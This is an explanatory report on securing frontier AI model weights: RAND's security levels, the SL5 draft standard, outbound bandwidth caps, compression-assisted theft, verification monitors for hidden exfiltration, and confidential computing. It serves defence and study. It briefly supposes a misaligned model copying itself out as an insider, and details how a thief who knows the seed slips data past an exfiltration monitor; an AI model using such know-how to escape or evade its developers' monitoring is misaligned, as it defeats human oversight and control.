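# Securing AI at the Datacenter or at the Company and Product

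## What can be taken, and the three levels at which it can be protected

AI security means protecting advanced AI models, and the knowledge used to make them, from theft and misuse. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Many developers then offer them over the internet to anyone who opens an account. Models can be protected at three levels. Datacenter-level measures are part of the buildings, chips, networks and daily operations where models train and run. Developer-level measures cover the staff, code, credentials and research of the company that makes the model. Product-level measures apply to the service that customers use, and include identity checks, usage limits and filters on requests and answers.

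How much protection each level offers depends on what the attacker wants to take. Much of the writing on the subject concerns one target, the model's weights.

### Model weights and where they sit

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over and over until the model's outputs improve. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the model processes each user request through a long series of multiplications with them. This process is called inference.

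Weights attract thieves because they contain the full result of an expensive training process and cost little to use. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to secure them, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief also needs computing power for inference, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training. An attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can then retrain the model to drop its safeguards, out of the developer's sight, and the developer cannot take the weights back once copies have spread.

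The weights have to be present wherever the model runs. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising how weights are laid out in a chip's memory, notes that inference runs on rented chips, in shared datacenters and across many regions, while the same version of the weights serves millions of requests. This gives an intruder more places to look for the weights, and more time to look, than training does. The paper also describes inference as the easiest phase to protect with software, because the weights do not change.

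*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies two facts that help defenders against exfiltration, which means moving protected data out of the place that holds it. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the current best, take up terabytes, and the server that holds them should send out little except text. The paper also identifies a disadvantage, which is that users make an enormous number of requests each day, so an attacker who compromises the server can hide stolen weights in a great deal of legitimate traffic.

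The company that owns a model's weights often doesn't own the datacenter where they run, so another company would have to build and operate the datacenter protections. Google runs its Gemini models in its own datacenters, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents much of its computing from Amazon and from Google, a direct competitor. OpenAI has rented heavily from Microsoft, and its Stargate infrastructure project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. Companies that rent out datacenter capacity are called compute providers, and they also rent from one another. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, kept its development machines at an outside cloud company. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that intruders got in that way in October 2026.

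### Four things an attacker may want

Besides the weights, attackers can target the developer's algorithmic secrets, its unpublished methods for training and running models. These are far harder to contain. RAND notes that a model's architecture is a much smaller piece of information than its weights, that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it to do their jobs. A cap on network traffic can't stop a researcher from describing a training method to a new employer.

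An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without accessing its files. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale.

An attacker may instead only want to use the model for fraud, hacking or something worse, or to resell access to it. An ordinary paid account may be enough, and a stolen one is cheaper. Incident responders at Google call the theft of such access "LLMjacking". Greig reports that they saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

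| What the attacker wants | Datacenter level | Developer level | Product level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Strong: isolation, guarded sites, limits on outgoing data, encryption during use | Strong: few people with access, vetted staff, control over copies | Slight: query limits against attempts to reconstruct the model from its outputs |
| Algorithmic secrets | Partial: protects code on the machines, but not what people remember | Main defence: compartments, staff vetting, secure laptops and code stores | Almost none |
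| Abilities copied through answers | Almost none: the answers are supposed to leave | Partial: decides how much the answers reveal | Main defence: identity checks, usage limits, detection of bulk querying |
| Use of the model | Partial: keeps intruders from running jobs, and can cut off a customer | Partial: trains the model to refuse, guards staff credentials | Main defence: account security, filters, monitoring |

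Datacenter measures are strong in only one row of the table, but that row may be the most important. A thief who has the weights gets all the model's abilities at once and can use them without going through the product's filters.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines its subject as "security affected by decisions taken when planning, constructing, and operating AI data centers". It excludes decisions about developing or deploying models, or designing systems that use them, though it acknowledges that these matter too. A datacenter could therefore be perfectly secure by this definition while a customer distills a model served from it.

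Some measures depend on both the developer and the datacenter. The developer decides which of its employees may work with the weights, but the controls that enforce this decision run on datacenter machines. RAND wants authorised staff to reach the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and such an interface needs the cooperation of whoever runs the servers.

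### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND's study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways someone could get at model weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as unpatched software, an employee tricked into giving up a password, or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others take more resources, such as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the power a chip draws or the radiation it gives off. The list also includes bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these vectors against real systems. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

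Break-ins and side channels are problems for the datacenter, bribery and stolen passwords are mostly problems for the developer, and distillation, which RAND counts as an attack route, is a problem for the product. RAND concludes that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If that is true without exception, it is a serious objection to concentrating on any single level.

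RAND counts a route as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps must follow. An attack may begin with a phished password or a bribed engineer, but any theft over the network ends with terabytes of data leaving a place that holds the weights. A strong enough barrier at that exit would hinder many routes at once, including ones nobody has thought of. It would do nothing to prevent distillation, and little to stop someone from carrying the storage hardware out of the building. RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits on the rate of output from systems with access to the weights. Some thought these limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and damage legitimate use. Much of the case for favouring the datacenter depends on which group is right.

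### RAND's five security levels

The same study grades protection by the attacker it should withstand. Security levels SL1 to SL5 have become a common vocabulary in the field.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, best-effort encryption of weights |
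| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, encryption in transit, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing, four independent layers |
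| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

An insider is someone with authorised access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. Confidential computing uses chip features to keep data encrypted or isolated during use, so even the machine's owner cannot read it.

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts helped to score each attack route from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND then placed each countermeasure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route, and adjusted the result after further rounds of consultation. Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for everyone below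 the class of attacker that SL4 addresses, so a company needs to defend against those eight only if it expects attacks from a state.

The numbers pool the judgements of experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper end of the scale. Opinions there ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. It is safer to read SL4 and SL5 as goals than as measures known to work.

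The *International AI Safety Report* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public commitment. It also cites research suggesting that AI datacenters may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Two meanings of concentration

Proposals to "concentrate" security can mean shifting money and engineering from companies and products to the datacenter level. They can also mean keeping the most capable models at fewer sites, or developing them in fewer projects. Either change can be made without the other. A government could pay to harden every large datacenter in the country without closing any, and a developer could move all its weights to a single building with little security.

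The two ideas affect each other because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose each site that holds the weights has an independent 2% chance of a successful theft each year. With 20 sites, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With two sites, it is about 4%, and the same budget provides ten times as much money to protect each site. RAND recommends something similar as early as SL2, calling the consolidation of all copies on a limited number of monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls.

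This argument looks stronger than it is because it assumes that breaches at different sites are independent. Sites that run the same software share its flaws, and if one flaw gives attackers access to all of them, the risk is about the same for two sites as for 20. With fewer sites, a single breach or outage also does more damage.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI development is already concentrated in a small number of private labs, which face threats from states that no company can handle alone. The paper drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field should do next. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights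 eighth, so this group did not see the datacenter as the obvious place to focus all security effort.

### The public record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. RAND, writing earlier, knew of one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best available, and perhaps a second. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The two statements are consistent only if a leak doesn't count as a theft, but the distinction matters little to a defender because the weights get out either way.

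The closest case reported since then is at Fireworks, where intruders used the company's internal credentials in early October 2026 to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) says that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A Chinese-language account by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists the unfinished model weights of a few customers. The later intrusion, on October 24, came through the outside cloud company. Weights seem to have been exposed, but they were from customers' unfinished models at a hosting firm, and neither account describes the loss of a frontier developer's flagship model.

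How reassuring this short list is depends on the attacker. Companies do not always report breaches. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker acted alone and had no link to a foreign government. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intrusions by advanced groups typically last for years before discovery. Criminals who stole a famous model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, which would make the theft known. A state would have strong reason to run the model secretly, so it could have stolen one already without the theft appearing in the public record.

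## How a datacenter can keep model weights from leaving

Model weights are easier to guard than ideas because they are enormous and almost nobody needs direct access to them. The talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) noted that an algorithmic secret can be as short as a couple of lines of code. Weights are made up of numbers called parameters, and a trillion parameters take up two terabytes at two bytes each. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) contrasted weights with what security teams usually protect, such as source code or the emails of dissidents. Files like those can be copied out over an ordinary connection in seconds.

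Customers and most of the developer's staff need only the model's answers, not its weights. The programs that train the model, run it or examine its inner workings do need the weights, but these programs can run in the same datacenter where the weights are stored. A datacenter can therefore be designed to let in a lot of data and let out very little. Two designs from 2026 aim to do this. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is meant for a company's whole research operation, while RAND's secure inference datacenter would only run finished models.

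### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale, by 2028 or 2029. Its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that today's best practice falls short of SL5 and probably still will when AI research becomes automated. The group published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. A company that had prepared them should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

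The draft's threat model assumes an attacker that is the top-priority operation of a leading cyber power. The operation is comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It can also use the state's infrastructure and the access the state has built up over decades. The typical victim is a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more for that research than for sale. The draft also counts a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider that might try to copy itself out. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for that case, though many of the defences against spies would help.

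The company's research then moves to an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This slows researchers down but removes the route that most remote attacks use. The network may join several sites, including city offices, through encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Because training data and code can carry hidden attacks, outside data goes first to a separate staging area for automated screening, and people review whatever is flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening does not stop a sophisticated attacker.

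The weight enclaves sit within this network and hold the weights of the most capable models, along with the machines that need direct access to those weights. Researchers' tools, weaker models and most experiments stay outside and exchange data with the enclave through controlled interfaces. Each enclave must fit within one facility. A company can have enclaves at several facilities but cannot connect them directly, so any transfer too large for the outbound bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted physical media. This restriction could rule out training one model across several datacenters, which requires exchanging huge amounts of data between them. One speculative alternative in the draft is to carry updates between sites once a day.

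An intruder who reaches an enclave still has to run code there, so the draft blocks every program by default and allows only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. The AI chips themselves check the signatures before running anything. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and code that a model writes for a research experiment runs in a confined machine outside. An attacker might still combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, and current chips have no protection against this. Thiergart and colleagues propose either firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, or larger blocks of code that the company has verified as a whole.

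If all of this fails, the outbound bandwidth limit is the last barrier on the network. Hardware at the enclave's edge caps how much data can leave each second, even if nobody notices the theft. The cap only works if the weights are much larger than the legitimate outputs, and the draft calls for other controls when they aren't. A company can keep the cap low by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. It can also remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out, or send out only a plan for an experiment and let a weaker model carry it out.

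Weights and keys could also leak without the network, through side channels such as a chip's radio signals and power use, so the draft borrows the rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with radio shielding, and special equipment smooths the power supply. The rooms have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. The racks that hold the weights have their own shielding. Because someone could carry data out on a two-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket, people enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorised staff must be present at all times.

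The draft leaves some large questions open, including what the bandwidth limit should be and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It lets a company's own security chief certify the shielded rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that would give much assurance compared with government accreditation.

The network in this design has no publicly accessible parts, so a model inside it cannot serve customers over the internet. In 2025 Thiergart had listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5. The draft allows inference for the company's internal use, which suits the typical victim it describes. A developer that wants to sell access to the same model would have to run a copy somewhere less secure, and a thief would naturally target that copy.

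### RAND's datacenter for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, describes a purpose-built facility that only performs inference. The job is simpler than protecting a research operation, where people constantly need to try out new code. The design has three main elements:

- **Partitions.** The system consists of strictly separated parts, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically reach the others.
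- **One-way links.** Data diodes are hardware connections that carry data in a single direction, for example because one end can only transmit and the other can only receive. An attacker who sends something in through a diode cannot use the same connection to bring anything back.
- **Formally verified protocols.** Mathematical proofs show that the rules for passing data between partitions meet their specification in every case, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody tries.

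Proofs are easier for components that do little, and RAND wants purpose-built parts with as few features as possible, designed together from the overall concept down to the circuits. A proof covers only what its specification describes, so it would not rule out a leak through a chip's power use if the specification left that out. An inference service has to send answers back to its users, so at least one path must lead out, and a diode on that path does not control what the answers contain.

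RAND says that such datacenters can be built today with proven technologies. In its 2024 study, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, but the new claim applies to a much more restricted facility, with limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. A company that changes its software every week and serves millions of people could not operate under them. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the evidence so far comes from engineering analysis.

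Government guidance is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, compares AI datacenters with scientific supercomputers and lists the main threats and some possible solutions. It is groundwork for later guidelines on the computing equipment. A separate project will cover the building, the supply chain and the staff.

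### How much time a bandwidth limit gives

At least one large developer, Anthropic, already uses a version of the bandwidth limit. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the company's model weights. They are among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

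The protection that a limit gives is a matter of division:

time to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × cap × thief's share of the cap)

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending the weights out over a connection capped at 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days. If a thief can first compress them 16-fold, sending them takes 28 hours.

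A popular service needs a higher cap. Sending a million tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, takes 32 Mbit/s for the answers alone. At that rate, the full weights could leave in 5.8 days and the compressed weights in 8.7 hours. The table also includes a small internal service and a very large public one.

| Cap | Text it can carry | Time for full weights (2 terabytes) | Time after 16-fold compression |
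|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 Mbit/s | 10,000 tokens a second | 1.6 years | 36 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | About 310,000 tokens a second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 32 Mbit/s | 1 million tokens a second | 5.8 days | 8.7 hours |
| 93 Mbit/s | 1 terabyte a day, or about 2.9 million tokens a second | 2 days | 3 hours |

The last row uses an estimate from *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), a post by security researchers, that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. The post estimates that a frontier model's weights also take up roughly a terabyte, and concludes that a cap alone would delay a thief by about one day. A reader extrapolated from Google's traffic and estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of text per datacenter per day, and the same range for the weights. These are rough guesses, but both suggest that a mass-market model produces as much text in about a day as the size of its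 weights.

All the times in the table assume the thief uses the whole cap. That would block every legitimate answer, and someone would notice if the service stopped for hours. A thief who can use only 1% of a 32 Mbit/s cap needs 1.6 years to send out the full weights, or 36 days with compression.

A thief may find some of the cap easy to use, though, because it has to be high enough for the busiest hour and is partly idle most of the time. If average traffic is half the cap, a thief can use the other half without delaying any answers. At 32 Mbit/s, that cuts the theft to 11.6 days, or 17 hours with compression, and monitoring has to catch it in that time. Keeping copies at several sites weakens the caps further, because an attacker who breaks into ten datacenters can take a tenth of the weights from each. Ten caps of 10 Mbit/s then delay the theft no longer than a single cap of 100 Mbit/s.

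Bandwidth limits therefore suit internal research models much better than mass-market ones. A few thousand researchers can work with little output text, so a cap set for them could delay a thief for months, even one who controls every machine inside, while a cap set for a mass-market service might delay the same thief for only hours. This may explain some of the disagreement among RAND's experts over output limits.

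Greenblatt was more hopeful about public services, at least for a developer's best model. A company that expects a model to generate far more text than it was trained on would usually do better to spend more on training and get a stronger model. Training data tends to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the total output of a top model should not vastly exceed the size of its weights. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to defeat the datacenter's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without that guarantee.

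In a later note, Greenblatt found the idea somewhat less compelling because companies had begun to release smaller models. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters could leave through a 32 Mbit/s cap in 14 hours, or in 52 minutes after 16-fold compression. But models now do a lot of intermediate reasoning that users never need to see. This helps the defender because the amount of text leaving the datacenter grows more slowly than the amount of computing.

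### Compressing the weights and compressing the answers

The factor of 16 comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., January 2026). Companies already compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models still have to answer quickly. A thief can compress the weights much more because they can accept a slow and costly recovery afterwards.

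The 16-fold figure is relative to the uncompressed original, which uses 16 bits per parameter. The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter, which is 14-fold rather than 16-fold, lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 56.5% to 54.9%. If a company already runs its model at 4 bits per parameter, a thief can shrink the file on the server only about fourfold. Starting from either version, the stolen file would be roughly 125 gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

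A 7-billion-parameter model did worse. At about 1.5 bits per parameter its score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5%, and even at 3 bits it reached only 65.5%, though the researchers put far less effort into recovering its performance. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold. That estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and nobody ran the restored model through the full tests. A defender can reasonably plan for 16-fold compression, but no experiment has yet confirmed that figure for a frontier model.

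Brown and colleagues also say that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days. Their calculation assumes a model of 1.8 trillion parameters and a thief who controls 200,000 customer accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. It also assumes 32-fold compression, twice the headline figure. If users receive only text, stealing the full weights would take about 16 years, and stealing the compressed weights would take 188 days. If each user also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and less than four days.

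Compression also makes a thief less likely to get caught. The researchers assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, in the text-only case, a thief would have about a 0.2% chance of finishing undetected with the full weights and an 83% chance with compressed weights. Better monitoring would lower both figures, and their model doesn't account for the extra attention a busier thief might attract.

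The paper tests three ways to protect the weights themselves:

- **Making the model harder to compress.** Extra training made compression only 3% to 10% more costly for the thief.
- **Changing the weights at intervals.** The model keeps working as before, but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. The researchers found a way for a thief to undo this for a single layer, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.
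- **Watermarking.** The defender hides a short code in the weights that records when and where that copy was in use. It takes a tenth of a second to add and survived further training. The researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

They prefer the watermark because it is cheap and reasonably robust. It cannot stop a theft, but it could show which datacenter lost the weights. They also recommend strict upload limits, and suggest keeping language models on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound. The language model servers would then send out only text, and could have a much lower limit.

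Defenders can use compression too. If answers leave the protected area compressed and a less sensitive model outside restores them, defenders can lower the cap. Greenblatt proposed this in 2024 and hoped for a hundredfold reduction. According to the 2026 post, its companion paper, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), shrank real chatbot conversations to about 9% or 10% of their original size without losing a word. On maths and coding problems, it reached about 3% by asking the model to restate its answer as briefly as possible.

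The most extreme method in *Text compression can help secure model weights* replaces the large model's text output with yes-or-no answers. A small model attempts a problem and then asks the large one ten questions, whose answers take up ten bits in total. This closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. However, the small model did nearly as well on the easier tests when it answered its own questions. The paper describes the method as not ready for production.

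A tenfold reduction in outgoing data would let the mass-market service, which produces a million tokens a second, run on 3.2 Mbit/s. At that rate, a thief would need 58 days to send out the full weights, or 3.6 days if they were compressed by a factor of 16. Because the thief's compression factor is larger than the defender's, 3.6 days is still shorter than the 5.8 days calculated for uncompressed weights without the reduction.

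### Checking that the answers are genuine

A thief can hide stolen weights in a model's ordinary responses through the choice of words. At many points in a sentence, the model could reasonably continue with either of two words, and a compromised server can use the next bit of the stolen file to select one. A bandwidth limit slows this kind of theft but does not reveal it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking whether a server's answers match what the model should have produced. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, but a starting number called the seed determines the random choices. Anyone with the model, the user's request and the seed can therefore work out which tokens the server should have sent. The system logs requests, answers and seeds, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample. Because the trusted server already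 has the complete answer, it can process all the tokens at once, typically with three to ten times the throughput of generating them. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger assurance, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model of moderate size.

The rerun does not match exactly even when no one has tampered with the output. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. The resulting tiny differences occasionally change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. About 2% of tokens in the experiments could change this way. The checker has to tolerate such mismatches, so a thief can hide some data among them. For an open model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing text, with false alarms on under 1% of tokens. A theft that would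 otherwise take a day would then take more than 200 days.

That figure is a limit on how much a thief can send without failing the check. The 2025 paper left each company to decide when its security team should act. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest policy, an alarm at the first token that the rule classed as dangerous. Over runs of 250 answers, the alarm went off on at least 98% of the honest runs. It also missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed.

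Their alternative gathers evidence over many answers. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight that the monitor sets before it examines the answer. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 200. Honest traffic does not raise the evidence on average, so the chance that it ever sets off the alarm is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The full method averages seven such scores, because a mismatch is more suspicious when the choice between the two tokens was not close. With an allowance for errors in estimating q, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%.

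In tests on four open models, the new monitor raised no false alarms and caught every run by a thief who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can tamper only where an honest mismatch would be likely, which is much harder to catch. On one model the monitor caught every such attack at 0.026 bits per token, while on another it caught none even at 0.030 bits per token. The guarantee also assumes that users' requests and the serving software stay similar to those used to estimate q, so a company would have to recalibrate when either changes.

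The attacks that got through leak data very slowly. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief who tampered with every answer from a service sending a million tokens a second would need about 17 years to extract the trillion-parameter model, or about one year if the weights were first compressed 16-fold. By then the model would be out of date. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights might need only that key.

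Checking and capping the output also don't stop an attacker who uses the weights without removing them. Greenblatt notes that hackers who control a datacenter could run the model there without monitoring. That would be less damaging than losing the weights, since the defender can end it by regaining control of the machines, but it could still cause serious harm.

The verification scheme also works only if the trusted server runs the right code, nobody alters the logs, and the thief cannot predict which answers the server will check. The bandwidth limit must cover every outgoing cable. When a developer rents its computing, the people with physical access to the servers and cables work for the compute provider.

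## Trusting the companies that own the datacenters

A developer that rents its computing shares control of the machines with the compute provider. *CloakLM* describes the usual division, in which the developer runs its own software and drivers on the rented machines, while the provider owns the servers, the chip-to-chip links and the network, parts of which other customers may share. A developer that moves its protection into the datacenter therefore has to trust the provider more. The developer may never find out if the provider is careless or wants the weights for itself.

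### The dispute over Claude's weights

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy by running Claude on other companies' machines. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, commits Anthropic to stronger protection as its models become more capable. Its ASL-3 standard, which covered the Claude weights in question, promised a high level of protection against most attackers who might try to steal them. Habryka's post, from November, rests on four premises:

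1. The standard lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it should stop, and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many of their cloud regions, so the weights were probably in many of their ordinary datacenters. Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its own team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Anthropic probably had no cameras there, and no access logs that it could be sure were genuine.
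4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine.

The post did not accuse anyone of theft. Habryka thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud without exception. Clinton could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the policy did not cover such an attack. A May 14, 2025 update had excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the standard. A footnote defined them as insiders who have access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access.

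The policy did not specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic. Karnofsky thought that the word also covered people at partner companies, and cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, and none of them had read it that way. He estimated that the exclusion covered 2,000 to 3,000 people on Karnofsky's reading, and that readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky then said that the exclusion was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, but he could not explain why the footnote's wording was broader. That narrower meaning weakened Anthropic's defence, because a datacenter manager who can reach the servers but has no permission to access the weights would no longer be an excluded insider. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but was not confident.

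The two also disagreed about motive. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft. In an exchange on X, Habryka imagined a case in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing a rival's weights made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would pay only if exposure cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. A critic objected that executives do not calculate this way about a felony that could send them to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions with less to gain.

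Another commenter defended the cloud companies' hardware. Amazon's Nitro system, which runs its rented servers, has no administrator account that lets Amazon's staff read customer data, even for maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. This is a good answer to the worry that staff could log in, but it seems to be weaker evidence of protection against a team that opens a server and attaches equipment to it with management's help.

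Habryka showed that the policy was ambiguous on an important point, and Karnofsky agreed to push for clearer wording. The post did not show that anyone could extract Claude's weights, because its fourth premise relied on a general view of datacenter hardware rather than a test of the machines Anthropic used. Clinton's assurance has a similar weakness because it included no details that an outsider could check. It does seem clear that Anthropic had not designed the standard to stop a determined compute provider.

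An executive's approval may also matter less than the dispute suggests. A foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten a technician who already works in the building. The technician would have less time and less cover than an official team, but could reach the same machines.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is the main technical way to use a provider's machines without trusting its staff. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, publishes few details of its own version. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on the company's H100 chips from patents, open-source code and experiments. A developer's weights reach the chip in five steps:

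1. **Identity.** During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the model's calculations. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use the key.
2. **Isolated memory.** The developer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the server. The server's main processor (CPU) encrypts this machine's memory with a temporary key that the provider's own software never receives.
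3. **A protected link.** The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive further keys from it. They use these keys to encrypt the commands and data that pass between them, while the GPU blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory.
4. **Attestation.** The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed report of their state and of the software they have loaded. The signatures lead back to the manufacturers, so someone far away can check that the chips are genuine.
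5. **Release of the weights.** The weights arrive encrypted. The developer's key server compares the reports with a list of approved hardware and software, and sends the decryption key only if they match.

Attestation shows that a genuine chip started up with particular software. That software may still have flaws, and attestation alone does not show which building the chip is in. The protection also has to cover every machine that handles the weights because, according to *CloakLM*, a single unprotected server in the group undermines it.

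*CloakLM* reports that most inference runs without confidential computing, and cites added delays of about 10% to 20% as a reason. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on the same server with the protection on and off, and found much less overhead on the generation of chips after the H100.

| Job on Blackwell chips | Loss of speed |
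|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Inference with a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Inference with the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
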